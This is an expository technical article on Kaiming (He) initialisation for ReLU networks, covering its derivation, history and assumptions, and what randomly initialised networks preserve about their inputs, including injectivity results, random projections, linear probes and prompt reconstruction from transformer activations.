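# Kaiming initialisation and what untrained neural networks reveal about their inputs

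## Networks before training: layers, weights and activations

Kaiming initialisation is a rule for choosing a neural network's random starting weights before training. It sets their typical size so that signals neither shrink nor grow too much as they pass through many layers. The rule is named after Kaiming He, and many researchers call it He initialisation. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) introduced it in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, while building image classifiers at Microsoft Research. The same paper reported an error rate below a human's on ImageNet, a standard test of sorting photographs into 1,000 categories.

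A network in this starting state has learned nothing, but its activations still depend on the input in an orderly way, and quite simple statistical tools can recover a good deal about the input from them. This complicates interpretability research, which tries to work out what trained networks compute and how, because researchers often use an untrained network for comparison.

### What a layer computes

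A neural network is a calculation with many adjustable numbers. It takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture, and sends it through a series of layers, each of which turns one list into another. Each layer consists of units. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by that input's weight, then adds up the products and one more number, the bias. The total is the unit's pre-activation. The unit then applies a fixed nonlinear function to the total to get its activation, the number it passes on.

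The most important nonlinear function here is the rectifier, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. With inputs $x_j$, weights $W_{ij}$ and bias $c_i$, unit $i$ has the pre-activation $y_i = \sum_j W_{ij} x_j + c_i$ and the activation $\max(0, y_i)$. Without the nonlinear step, stacking layers would be pointless, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum.

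Suppose a layer of two units receives the inputs 2, 1 and 3. The first unit has weights 0.5, −1 and 0.2 and a bias of 0.1. Its pre-activation is 1 − 1 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7, which the ReLU leaves unchanged. The second has weights −0.4, 0.3 and −0.5 and no bias, so its pre-activation is −0.8 + 0.3 − 1.5 = −2, which the ReLU turns into 0. The layer's activations form the vector (0.7, 0), also called the layer's representation of the input.

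Each unit in the example has three inputs, so its fan-in, written *n*, is 3. Fan-ins in real networks are much larger. In a convolutional layer, the usual kind in image networks, each unit takes its inputs from a small patch of the previous layer, across all of that layer's channels (parallel maps of activations). A patch of 3 by 3 positions across 256 channels gives a fan-in of 2,304.

### Why the weights start out random

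Training adjusts the weights and biases to reduce some measure of error on examples. It uses the gradient, which lists how fast the error would rise if each weight or bias alone increased slightly. A training step moves each of these values slightly in the direction that lowers the error. Backpropagation, the standard method for computing the gradient, starts from the error at the output and sends an error signal back, layer by layer, through the same weights that carried the activations forward.

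This procedure needs starting weights, and it fails if they are all set to the same value. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams explained why in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, a 1986 book chapter. If two units in a layer begin with the same incoming weights and the same outgoing weights, they compute the same activation for every input. The error signal travels back in proportion to the outgoing weights, so both units also receive the same signal and the same update. They therefore stay identical however long training continues, and a layer of a thousand such units can do no more than a layer with one.

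The chapter's remedy was to start the system with "small random weights", which make the units differ from the first step even if all the biases start at zero. The passage doesn't specify how small the weights should be. The networks were solving simple logical puzzles with a handful of units, and they had so few layers that a poor choice of weight size could do little harm.

### Why their size matters

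Programs usually draw starting weights from a distribution centred on zero, often the Gaussian bell curve. The distribution's variance is the average squared distance of the draws from their mean, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. Because the mean is zero, the variance alone determines the weights' typical size. Larger weights produce larger pre-activations and therefore larger activations, which are the inputs to the next layer.

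If each layer multiplies the typical size of the signal by a factor *b*, then *L* layers multiply it by $b^L$.

| Factor per layer | After 5 layers | After 10 layers | After 30 layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 0.17 | 0.028 | 0.000023 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.4 | 5.4 | 29 | 24,000 |

A factor of 0.7 or 1.4 per layer may not be a serious mistake in a network of five layers, but over 30 layers 0.7 makes the signal about 44,000 times smaller and 1.4 makes it about 24,000 times larger. The error signal compounds in the same way as it travels back through the network. According to He and colleagues, a factor above one leads to infinite outputs and training diverges, while a factor below one makes the gradients so small that training stalls.

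### Initialisation before 2015

A unit that sums 2,000 random products tends to have a larger total than one that sums 20, so weights should be smaller where the fan-in, *n*, is larger. In 1998, Yann LeCun and colleagues advised drawing the weights with variance 1/*n*, but this did not become standard practice. Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, started from the common habit of drawing weights uniformly between $-1/\sqrt{n}$ and $1/\sqrt{n}$. This range also shrinks as the fan-in grows, but it gives the weights a variance of only 1/(3*n*). In a network of near-linear units, each layer then cuts the variance of the signal to a third. Over five layers, the depth of the deepest networks they trained, the variance falls by a factor of 243 and the size of the signal by a factor of about 16.

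Glorot and Bengio wanted to keep the signal steady both forward and backward through the network. The forward condition is that the weight variance times the number of units feeding a layer equals one. The backward condition is the same, but uses the number of units in the layer itself. Both can hold only when neighbouring layers are equally wide, so they proposed a compromise variance of $2/(n_{in} + n_{out})$. This is now known as Xavier initialisation, after Glorot's first name, and its forward version is again 1/*n*. They checked it by measuring the average factor by which a layer stretches small changes in its input. This was about 0.5 under the old method and 0.8 under the new one, which is closer to one but still below it.

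Their analysis also shows that if every layer shrinks signals by the same factor in both directions, learning slows throughout the network, not only in the earliest layers. The gradient for a weight is the activation coming into it multiplied by the error signal coming back. In early layers the error signal has faded, and in late layers the activations have, so the product is about equally small everywhere.

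All of this assumed units that behave almost linearly near zero, but the field was moving to ReLUs, which don't. Until then, deep networks had often needed unsupervised pre-training, a preliminary stage of learning from unlabelled data, to reach a usable starting point. In 2011, Glorot and colleagues reported in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* that deep ReLU networks could reach their best performance without pre-training when given large labelled datasets, so the random initial weights became more important.

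AlexNet, the best-known network of the period, used a cruder rule than any of these. It had eight layers of weights and won the ImageNet competition in 2012. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, a reprint of the original paper, report initialising the weights in every layer with a standard deviation of 0.01, whatever the fan-in. They set the biases in several layers to 1 so that the ReLUs there would begin with positive inputs. The 1998 advice would have given a standard deviation of about 0.05 in the first layer, where the fan-in is 363, and 0.016 in the last, where it is 4,096. The network still trained, in roughly 90 passes through the data. Chintala (2014), in an online post, described retraining it with the 1998 scaling and reaching the same error in 50 passes.

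A fixed standard deviation of 0.01 slowed training in shallower networks, but according to He and colleagues, networks with more than about eight convolutional layers had trouble converging at all. Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, faced this problem with the VGG networks, which have between 11 and 19 layers. They first trained the 11-layer version, which was shallow enough to learn from random weights. They then copied its first four convolutional layers and its last three layers into the deeper versions, so that only the layers in between began with random weights. After submitting the paper, they found that Glorot and Bengio's procedure made this extra step unnecessary.

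He and colleagues later worked out how far off the fixed value was for a VGG network with ten convolutional layers. Their own rule asks for standard deviations between 0.059 in the narrowest layers and 0.021 in the widest. A value of 0.01 is therefore too small by a factor of 5.9 in some layers and only 2.1 in others. Multiplied together between the tenth convolutional layer and the second, these factors leave the gradient about 17,000 times smaller than it should be. (The two papers disagree on what the fixed value was. Simonyan and Zisserman give 0.01 as the variance, which would mean a standard deviation of 0.1. That is probably a slip: at 0.1 the weights in the widest layers would have been nearly five times too large, and signals would have exploded, whereas the reported trouble was gradients dying away.)

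The Xavier rule was a clear improvement on this, but the signal still shrinks in a ReLU network. *On weight initialization in deep neural networks* (Kumar, 2017) calculates that the variance of the activations is multiplied by about 0.51 at each layer (the exact figure is a half; 0.51 comes from rounding). The size of the signal is proportional to the square root of the variance, so it is multiplied by 0.71 at each layer, almost exactly the 0.7 in the table above. Kaiming He and colleagues found that a 22-layer network initialised this way could still learn, though a little late, but a 30-layer one stalled completely. Their rule doubles the variance of the weights to 2/*n* to make up for what the ReLU removes, and the 30-layer network trained with it.

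### Probes and controls

A trained network has millions of weights, set by training rather than by hand, and inspecting them reveals little about what the network has learned. Researchers often use probes to find out more. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained a separate, very simple classifier to predict each picture's label from the activations of a single layer. They kept the network unchanged while training the probe, and compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points to measure temperature. A linear probe can only compute weighted sums of the activations and compare them, so if it predicts the labels well, the activations must contain information about the labels in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

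A probe can be trained to predict a different label from the one the network was trained to predict. Researchers now attach probes after each layer of a language model to test for properties chosen in advance. *LPASS* (2025), a study of compressed language models used to detect security flaws in software, gives the number of lines in a piece of code as an example.

A probe's score is hard to interpret by itself. Some patients who take a new drug would have recovered anyway, so a drug trial compares patients who take the drug with a control group who take a placebo. Ideally, the two groups differ only in what is being tested. An obvious control for what a network has learned is a network with the same layers that still has its random starting weights, tested on the same inputs with the same kind of probe.

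Probes are meant to measure what a network has learned, but they can also do well on an untrained network. Alain and Bengio tried them on a small convolutional network for recognising handwritten digits, where guessing would be wrong about 90% of the time. Before the network had any training, the probes' error fell from 8% to 2% through its random layers, with the largest drop at the first ReLU. The probes had been trained on labelled digits, but the network had not. A 2% probe error on a trained copy of the network would therefore not, on its own, be evidence that training had made the digits easier to tell apart.

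## How the He rule sets the size of the starting weights

In a ReLU network, the Xavier rule's weight variance of 1/*n* halves the signal's mean square (the average of its squared values) at every layer. He and colleagues found the correction by redoing Glorot and Bengio's calculation with the ReLU included. They followed the variance of the pre-activations from one layer to the next and solved for the weight variance that keeps it constant.

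### The signal going forward

A unit in layer $l$ with fan-in $n_l$ and zero bias has pre-activation $y_l = \sum_j w_j x_j$, where the $w_j$ are its weights and the $x_j$ are the previous layer's activations. $E[\cdot]$ denotes an average over random draws and $\mathrm{Var}[\cdot]$ a variance. He and colleagues assume that the weights are drawn independently from one distribution with mean zero. They also assume that the activations share their own distribution and are independent of one another and of the weights.

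Under these assumptions the variances of the $n_l$ products simply add up. Each product has mean zero because its weight does, so its variance is the average of $w^2x^2$, which splits into $\mathrm{Var}[w]$ times $E[x^2]$. Therefore

$$\mathrm{Var}[y_l] = n_l \, \mathrm{Var}[w_l] \, E[x_l^2].$$

The last factor is the mean square of the activations, which differs from their variance unless their mean is zero. Glorot and Bengio could ignore the difference because the near-linear units they had in mind give activations centred on zero. A ReLU never gives a negative activation, so the mean of its activations is above zero. If the pre-activations follow a bell curve centred on zero with variance 1, the activations have a mean square of 0.5 but a variance of only 0.34. Using the variance by mistake would give a weight variance of about 2.9/*n*, and the signal would grow with depth.

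What remains is to express $E[x_l^2]$ through the previous layer's pre-activations. If the weights there have a distribution symmetric around zero and the bias is zero, the pre-activation $y_{l-1}$ is also symmetric around zero. Positive and negative values then contribute equally to its mean square, and the ReLU removes the negative ones. Du and Shen (2023), in *Kaiming Initialization*, a set of lecture notes, write this step as an integral over the density $p$ of the pre-activation:

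$$E[x_l^2] = \int_0^\infty y^2 p(y)\,dy = \frac{1}{2}\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} y^2 p(y)\,dy = \frac{1}{2}\mathrm{Var}[y_{l-1}].$$

Putting the two results together gives the change over one layer, and multiplying over all the layers gives the change from the first to the last:

$$\mathrm{Var}[y_l] = \frac{1}{2} n_l \mathrm{Var}[w_l] \, \mathrm{Var}[y_{l-1}], \qquad \mathrm{Var}[y_L] = \mathrm{Var}[y_1] \prod_{l=2}^{L} \frac{1}{2} n_l \mathrm{Var}[w_l].$$

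The simplest way to keep this product from shrinking or growing exponentially with depth is to make every factor equal to one:

$$\frac{1}{2} n_l \mathrm{Var}[w_l] = 1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \mathrm{Var}[w_l] = \frac{2}{n_l}.$$

He and colleagues therefore draw the weights from a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sqrt{2/n_l}$ and start all biases at zero. The first layer's weights should strictly have a variance of 1/*n*, because no ReLU has acted on the raw input, but they use 2/*n* there too for simplicity. An extra factor of two in a single layer does no harm because it doesn't compound.

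### One convolutional layer in numbers

A convolutional layer with 3 × 3 filters and 64 input channels has a fan-in of 9 × 64 = 576. The He rule gives its weights a variance of 2/576, or 0.0035, and a standard deviation of 0.059. If the activations entering the layer have a mean square of 1, the pre-activations have a variance of 576 × 2/576 = 2. The ReLU halves this, so the next layer also receives activations with a mean square of 1.

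| Weights | Standard deviation | Variance of pre-activations | Mean square after ReLU | Size of signal after 10 such layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| He rule, 2/*n* | 0.059 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Xavier rule, 1/*n* | 0.042 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| Fixed value | 0.01 | 0.058 | 0.029 | 0.00000002 |

The last column takes the square root of the mean square to give the size of the signal.

### The error signal coming back

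Training also requires a usable error signal in the early layers, so He and colleagues repeat the calculation for the backward pass. The fan-out, written $\hat{n}$, is the number of connections from each activation to units in the next layer. In a convolutional layer with *d* filters of *k* × *k* positions, it equals $k^2 d$, whereas the fan-in is $k^2$ times the number of input channels.

Let $\Delta x_l$ be the gradient of the error with respect to one activation entering layer $l$, and $\Delta y_l$ the gradient with respect to one of the layer's pre-activations. Backpropagation computes $\Delta x_l$ as a sum of $\hat{n}_l$ products, each a weight times a $\Delta y_l$. The ReLU's slope is 1 for positive pre-activations and 0 for negative ones, so $\Delta y_l$ equals $\Delta x_{l+1}$ where the pre-activation was positive and is zero elsewhere. Half of the pre-activations are positive on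 average, and the mean square of the error signal halves as a result:

$$\mathrm{Var}[\Delta x_l] = \frac{1}{2} \hat{n}_l \mathrm{Var}[w_l] \, \mathrm{Var}[\Delta x_{l+1}].$$

The condition for a steady error signal is then $\mathrm{Var}[w_l] = 2/\hat{n}_l$, the same rule with fan-out in place of fan-in. The two rules give different values when a layer has different numbers of input and output channels. For 3 × 3 filters going from 64 channels to 128, the standard deviation is 0.059 with fan-in and 0.042 with fan-out.

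Glorot and Bengio had handled the same conflict by averaging the two fan numbers. He and colleagues show that no compromise is necessary. If the weights follow the backward version, each layer multiplies the variance of the forward signal by $n_l/\hat{n}_l$, its number of input channels divided by its number of output channels. One layer's output channels are the next layer's input channels, so the product across layers reduces to the number of channels entering the second layer divided by the number leaving the last.

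In the ten-layer VGG network from the previous section, this ratio is 64/512, so the forward signal ends up at about 0.35 of its original size. Adding layers in the middle would not change this. He and colleagues used the backward version for their main ImageNet networks and report that all the models in their paper converged with either the forward or the backward version.

### Leaky rectifiers

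The same paper introduced a variant of the ReLU that multiplies negative pre-activations by a slope *a* instead of setting them to zero. When *a* is small and fixed this is a leaky ReLU, and He and colleagues also let training adjust it. The negative half of the pre-activations now contributes $a^2$ times what the positive half does, so the mean square after the unit is $\frac{1}{2}(1+a^2)\mathrm{Var}[y]$ and the condition becomes

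$$\frac{1}{2}(1+a^2)\, n_l \mathrm{Var}[w_l] = 1.$$

The formula gives the ordinary He rule when *a* = 0 and the Xavier variance of 1/*n* when *a* = 1, which makes the unit linear. He and colleagues started their adjustable slopes at 0.25, where the weights should be only 3% smaller than for an ordinary ReLU.

### Which assumptions the rule needs

The result of the 2015 derivation holds even though some of its assumptions are false for any real network, because the proof doesn't need them. Activations in the same layer are not independent, because the units that produce them all receive the same inputs. They also don't share a distribution in any obvious sense once the input is a particular photograph.

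To see why, hold the input and all the earlier layers fixed, so that the $x_j$ are ordinary numbers, and let only this layer's weights vary. Then

$$E[y^2] = \sum_j \sum_k E[w_j w_k]\, x_j x_k = \mathrm{Var}[w] \sum_j x_j^2.$$

Every term with $j \neq k$ vanishes because the two weights are independent and each has mean zero, so correlations among the activations do not affect the result. Nguyen (2021), in *A Fully Rigorous Proof of the Derivation of Xavier and He's Initialization*, applies this argument layer by layer to a fully connected network, where each unit takes input from the whole previous layer. Under the He rule, Nguyen's formula implies that, for any fixed input, the expected square of every hidden activation exactly equals the mean square of the input's components, whatever the widths of the layers.

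Hanin and Rolnick (2018), in *How to Start Training*, prove the same for any fixed input. They also prove that a weight variance above 2/*n* makes the expected squared size grow exponentially with depth, while a variance below 2/*n* makes it shrink exponentially. *The Benefits of Over-parameterization at Initialization in Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) likewise assumes nothing about how the data are distributed, and notes that most earlier guarantees needed either infinitely wide layers or strict conditions on the inputs.

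The He rule requires a layer's weights to be independent of its incoming activations. This is true at initialisation because the program draws each layer's weights separately. Independence fails as soon as training begins, because training adjusts the weights in response to the activations. Glorot and Bengio had already pointed out that simple variance calculations then stop working. The rule therefore applies only to the starting weights.

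Symmetry is necessary for the halving step. Suppose a unit has a single input of 1, and its weight is 2 with probability one fifth and −0.5 otherwise. The weight has mean zero and variance 1, but the ReLU keeps 80% of the mean square instead of half, because the rare positive value contributes that much. Asymmetric weights would matter less in wide layers, where each unit adds up hundreds of terms of comparable size and the total is nearly symmetric whatever the weights' distribution.

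The starting weights need the right variance, but they don't have to be Gaussian. In Hanin and Rolnick's experiments, uniformly distributed weights preserved the signal as well as Gaussian weights with the same variance. They also found that the Keras software library's Gaussian version of the rule discarded draws more than two standard deviations from the mean. This lowers the variance of the weights by about 23%, enough to make the mean square after 100 layers less than a hundred-billionth of what it should be.

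Zero biases also help keep the pre-activations symmetric about zero. AlexNet's starting biases of 1 push most pre-activations above zero. If the weighted sum follows a bell curve with a variance of 1, a ReLU with such a bias keeps about 96% of the mean square instead of half. Small random biases centred on zero would be less disruptive because the pre-activations would stay symmetric. Each layer would add the biases' variance to the total, so under the He rule the signal's variance would grow linearly with depth rather than exponentially.

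The backward derivation has an awkward assumption of its own, that whether a unit is active is independent of the error signal reaching it. Both depend on the same input and partly on the same weights. Nguyen removes this assumption for the gradient of the network's output. Reversing the signs of all the weights coming into a unit turns the unit from active to inactive, or the reverse, while the squares that enter the calculation stay the same. A symmetric distribution makes the two cases equally likely, so exactly half of the mean square gets through on average. (The gradient of the error also includes a factor for how wrong the output was. That factor depends on the task, and no rule for the weights can fix it in advance.)

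### Average size and typical size

These exact results describe an average over many random networks, but anyone training a network has only one. The average can be misleading when random factors multiply. Suppose each layer multiplies the signal by 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. The average factor is 1, so the average signal stays the same at any depth. But a typical network has about equal numbers of each factor, and each pair of 0.5 and 1.5 multiplies the signal by 0.75. After 100 layers, the typical signal is about 0.0000006 of its original size, and the average stays the same only because of a few enormous outliers.

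Random ReLU layers behave in a milder version of this way, and how mild depends on their width. Sussillo and Abbott (2014), in *Random Walk Initialization for Training Very Deep Feedforward Networks*, addressed the problem two months before He and colleagues published their rule. They described the logarithm of the error signal's size as a random walk, with one random step per layer, and looked for the weight size that gives the walk no tendency to drift up or down. For ReLU layers of *N* units they found that the standard deviation should be

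$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}} \; \exp\!\left(\frac{1.2}{N - 2.4}\right)$$

for layers of six or more units. The first factor is the He rule. The second is a correction for narrow layers, which they obtained by fitting a curve to simulations, and it amounts to 1.2% at a width of 100.

Kogler, Schwarz and Kittle (2026) later analysed this rigorously for leaky ReLU networks in *Optimal Initialization in Depth*. They prove that the logarithm of the signal's size, divided by the number of layers, approaches a constant λ as depth increases, which they call the Lyapunov exponent. The typical signal after *L* layers is therefore about $e^{\lambda L}$ times its original size. Under the He rule, λ is negative at every width they tabulate, and for wide layers with a slope close to zero it is roughly −5/(4*d*), where *d* is the width. The following figures come from their exponents for a slope of 0.01, which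 makes the function nearly an ordinary ReLU.

| Width | Exponent under the He rule | Typical size after 30 layers | Typical size after 100 layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | −0.214 | 0.002 | 0.0000000005 |
| 32 | −0.041 | 0.3 | 0.02 |
| 128 | −0.010 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 1,024 | −0.001 | 0.97 | 0.9 |

At a width of 8, making the weights 24% larger cancels this drift, and Sussillo and Abbott's fitted formula gives the same figure. At a width of 128, the correction is 1%.

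Kogler and colleagues tested the corrected weights on handwritten digits with a network of 100 layers, each only 10 units wide. Over 100 random starts, their methods did much better than the He and Xavier rules. Most runs either never learned anything or reached more than 85% accuracy, so a better starting size mainly raised the chance of learning at all. This network is an extreme case, and their theorem excludes the ordinary ReLU, which has even more trouble in narrow layers. In a ReLU layer of width 8, all the pre-activations are negative with probability 1/256, and the layer then passes on no signal. Over 100 such layers, the chance of losing the signal completely is about one in three.

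Even without a downward drift, signal size varies between individual networks around the typical value. By Sussillo and Abbott's formula for the spread, a stack of 100 ReLU layers with 100 units each commonly ends up with an error signal three times larger or smaller than intended. Hanin and Rolnick prove that the expected fluctuation in squared size between layers grows exponentially with the sum of 1/width over all the hidden layers. They also tested whether this sum predicts how quickly a network starts to learn. Networks alternating between 30 and 10 units have the same sum as networks with a constant 15 units, because 1/30 + 1/10 = 2/15. Both kinds started learning at similar speeds at each depth, as did networks with all the wide layers first or all the narrow ones first. Networks with a constant 20 units have a smaller sum and started faster at every depth. To limit the fluctuations,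 width has to grow roughly in proportion to depth.

Residual networks, in which each block of layers adds its output to its input, need a further adjustment. Hanin and Rolnick show that the expected squared size can grow exponentially with the number of blocks, even when every weight follows the He rule, because the blocks' contributions accumulate. Multiplying the blocks' outputs by suitably small factors prevents this growth and also limits the fluctuations.

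### The experiments of 2015

He and colleagues used image networks with 64 to 512 or more channels per layer, where these effects of width are probably small. They compared the He and Xavier rules directly on ReLU networks trained on ImageNet. The 22-layer network, with 19 convolutional layers, learned under both rules, and Xavier weights delayed its learning only during the first few passes through the data.

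They built the 30-layer network by adding sixteen convolutional layers, each with 256 small filters, to a 14-layer one. It learned only under the He rule. With Xavier weights, its error stayed at its starting level for all nine passes they plotted, and further training didn't help. They monitored the gradients during the run and confirmed that they were vanishing.

The theory fits this pattern reasonably well. Xavier weights are smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ in each layer, which makes the signal about 2,000 times too small after 22 layers and 33,000 times too small after 30. A 2,000-fold shortfall evidently delays learning without preventing it. The shortfall in the VGG network, where similar networks had stalled, is between the two at 17,000-fold. These results give only a rough idea of how large a shortfall stops learning, since the networks differed in other ways and the paper shows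 one training curve for each rule and depth.

Hanin and Rolnick later gathered broader evidence by training fully connected networks, each as wide as it was deep, on handwritten digits. They counted how many passes through the data each network needed to reach 20% accuracy, averaged over five runs. Networks took longer to start learning when their weight variance made the signal explode or fade. With the correct variance, a 100-layer network started learning sooner than a 10-layer one.

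The He rule made little difference to how well a network performed once it had learned. The 14-layer network's first guess was wrong for 33.82% of pictures under the He rule and 33.90% under the Xavier rule, and He and colleagues saw no clear advantage for either. Replacing the ReLU with their adjustable-slope unit in the same network made a much larger difference, lowering the error to 32.64%.

A well-sized initial signal was enough to get the 30-layer network to learn, but the extra layers did not make it more accurate. Its error was 38.56%, nearly five percentage points higher than that of the 14-layer network He and colleagues had built it from. In the conference version of the paper, they trace this to a higher error on the training pictures, which rules out the explanation that the deeper network had merely memorised its examples. They called the problem still open.

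### What the rule leaves open

He and colleagues did not follow their own rule throughout. Their networks end in three fully connected layers, and for these they chose standard deviations of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.001, although the rule gives 0.022 for 4,096 connections. The reason was the size of the input. Their pixel values ranged from about −128 to 128, and a rule that preserves size delivers equally large numbers to the final step, which turns the network's outputs into probabilities by exponentiating them. Exponentials of such large numbers can exceed what a computer can represent. They could have rescaled the pictures instead, but that might have forced them to change other training settings. (If they kept these small values under both rules, the comparison with Xavier weights involves only the convolutional layers, and the shortfalls come down to about 700 at 22 layers and 12,000 at 30.)

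The He rule keeps the signal at whatever size the input had, so someone still has to choose a sensible size for the input.

All of these calculations, including the exact ones, also follow the signal from only one input at a time. A layer that produced the same vector for every picture would satisfy the condition if that vector had the right length, but a probe could recover nothing about the pictures from it. Whether a network keeps two pictures distinguishable depends on how the distance and angle between their activation vectors change from layer to layer, and the derivation includes neither quantity.

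## What it means for an untrained network to be informative

People who call an untrained network informative may mean any of four things:

1. The input is recoverable: someone with unlimited computing power could work it out from the activations.
2. The geometry survives: inputs that were close together stay close, and inputs that were far apart stay far apart.
3. A property is readable: a limited reader, such as a linear probe, can predict it from the activations.
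4. A variable is singled out: some part of the activations follows one abstract variable that a task needs and ignores the rest of the input.

### Recovering the input

A function is injective if it never gives two different inputs the same output. The output of an injective network determines the input, although finding that input may take an enormous amount of computing. Information theory also covers partial recovery. The entropy $H(X)$ is the average number of bits it takes to specify an input $X$, and $H(X \mid Z)$ is the number it still takes for someone who knows the activations $Z$. The difference is the mutual information:

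$$I(X;Z) = H(X) - H(X \mid Z).$$

For 1,024 equally likely pictures, the entropy $H(X)$ is 10 bits. A network preserves all 10 bits if it maps each picture to a different activation vector, and none if it maps them all to the same one.

A square matrix of random Gaussian weights is invertible with probability one, and activation functions such as leaky ReLU and tanh never map two different numbers to the same one. An untrained network built only from these parts is therefore injective with probability one, so it loses no information about its input. A ReLU can lose information because it maps all negative pre-activations to zero.

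In *Globally Injective ReLU Networks*, Puthawala, Kothari and colleagues (2020) worked out when a ReLU layer is injective. Recovering an input with *n* values means solving for *n* unknowns, and each active unit supplies one equation. If fewer than *n* units are active, some small change to the input leaves every output unchanged. A unit that is active for an input *x* is inactive for −*x*, and each of these inputs needs at least *n* active units, so the layer needs at least 2*n* units. Having 2*n* units is enough if each has a partner with the opposite weights, since max(0, *t*) − max(0, −*t*) = *t*.

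A layer with random weights needs more units to be injective. About half the units are active for a typical input, so slightly more than 2*n* units are usually enough to recover that input. But an injective layer must have enough active units for every input, and among so many input directions there is always one that activates unusually few.

For Gaussian weights and large *n*, Puthawala and colleagues proved that 3.3 units per input are too few for injectivity and 10.5 are enough. A later geometric argument gave a threshold of 8.34. Maillard, Bandeira and colleagues (2023), in *Injectivity of ReLU networks*, refuted that figure and predicted about 6.698, using methods from the physics of disordered materials. Xie (2026), in *The Injectivity Threshold of a Gaussian ReLU Layer*, has since proved that a sharp threshold exists and is at least 4 and below 7. Xie's numerical estimates are also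 near 6.698. At that width, the least favourable input activates only about 15% of the units.

These figures are for zero biases, as in the He rule. Puthawala and colleagues show that units with negative biases do not contribute to injectivity, so if half the biases were negative, the threshold would double to about 13.4.

Real networks rarely widen by a factor of 6.7 at every layer, so a typical untrained ReLU network isn't injective over all possible inputs. For a finite set of pictures, this hardly matters. If two inputs are separated by an angle θ, a random ReLU unit outputs zero for both with probability (π − θ)/2π, which is at most a half. If the unit is active for either input, its two outputs differ with probability one. The layer therefore gives both inputs the same output only when every unit outputs zero for both, and with 100 units the chance of that is below $10^{-30}$.

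Giryes, Sapiro and Bronstein (2015) give a related result in *Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights* for infinite sets of inputs that vary in only a few ways. An algorithm can approximately recover the input of a random layer from the layer's output, with an error that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the layer's width. The width needed depends on the number of ways the inputs vary, which for pictures may be far smaller than the number of pixels.

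Transformers, the usual architecture of language models, also preserve differences between inputs. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that a randomly initialised transformer almost surely gives any two different prompts different activations at the last position. The proof uses the squared distance between the two activation vectors, as a function of the weights. If every part of the network is real-analytic (a strong form of smoothness), this distance is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with zero volume. Weights that separate the two prompts are easy to construct, which rules out the first case. In the second case, a random draw from a continuous distribution has zero probability of landing in the set. Because the vocabulary and prompt length are finite, there are only finitely many prompts,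 so the result holds for all of them at once. The paper also proves that training by gradient descent doesn't undo this.

The proof excludes ReLUs but covers the smoother activation functions in current language models. It also assumes that the input is text. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that transformers are not injective when the input can be any list of vectors.

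The theorem gives no minimum gap between two activation vectors, and the size of the gap also matters in practice because computers round numbers. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts in each of several trained models. They counted a distance below $10^{-6}$ as a collision and found none. The closest pair in the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart. They did not run these tests on untrained transformers, where the gaps could be different.

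### Keeping distances and angles

An injective network could still send two nearly identical photographs to opposite ends of its activation space. It is a stricter requirement that the geometry of the data should roughly survive. For some small ε, and after rescaling all activations by one constant if necessary, every pair of inputs in the data set should satisfy

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\lVert x-y\rVert^2 \le \lVert f(x)-f(y)\rVert^2 \le (1+\varepsilon)\,\lVert x-y\rVert^2.$$

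The corresponding requirement for angles is that the cosine similarity of each pair changes by only a small amount.

A random projection meets this requirement with surprisingly few dimensions. It multiplies the input by a matrix of random numbers, as a randomly initialised layer does before its nonlinear step. Freksen (2021), in *An Introduction to Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms*, traces the central result to a 1984 paper by Johnson and Lindenstrauss. Their lemma guarantees that *N* points can be mapped into a space whose number of dimensions is proportional to $\log N/\varepsilon^2$ while preserving all pairwise distances to within ε. A random projection does this with good probability and also roughly preserves dot products.

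The number of dimensions needed to approximately preserve the distances between points does not depend on how many dimensions the points started with. According to the formula in *johnson_lindenstrauss_min_dim*, a function in the Python library scikit-learn, 7,894 dimensions are enough to keep all squared distances among 10,000 points within 10% of their original values, whether each point started with a hundred thousand coordinates or a billion.

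Each random unit gives a noisy measurement of the distance between two points. Its output for the vector between them is a Gaussian random number whose variance is proportional to the squared distance. Averaging the squares of 7,894 such outputs gives an estimate of the squared distance with a standard error of about 1.6%. An error of 10% is more than six standard errors and has a chance of less than one in a billion. Ten thousand points form about 50 million pairs, so probably none of them has an error that large.

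A projection can preserve the distances between data points even when the points can't be recovered from its outputs. A projection from a million dimensions down to 7,894 maps infinitely many inputs to each output, but two points in the data set are very unlikely to share an output.

Adding the ReLU changes the angles between inputs. In *A Johnson–Lindenstrauss Framework for Randomly Initialized CNNs*, Nachum, Hazła and colleagues (2021) give the known formula for a wide fully connected layer. Under this formula, two inputs at a right angle come out about 71 degrees apart, with a cosine similarity of about 0.32. The paper also reports that a single random convolutional layer leaves the cosine similarity of natural images almost unchanged. One layer distorts the geometry only mildly, but the distortion accumulates with depth.

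### What a limited reader can extract

Nikolaou and colleagues turned their theorem into an algorithm that reconstructs a prompt from its activations. At each position, it runs the model on candidate tokens (words or pieces of words) until the activations match. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from the activations of GPT-2 Small, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. The algorithm needs the model's weights and the activations at every position. A linear probe can extract far less information, and Nikolaou and colleagues note that a probe's failure does not show that the information is missing.

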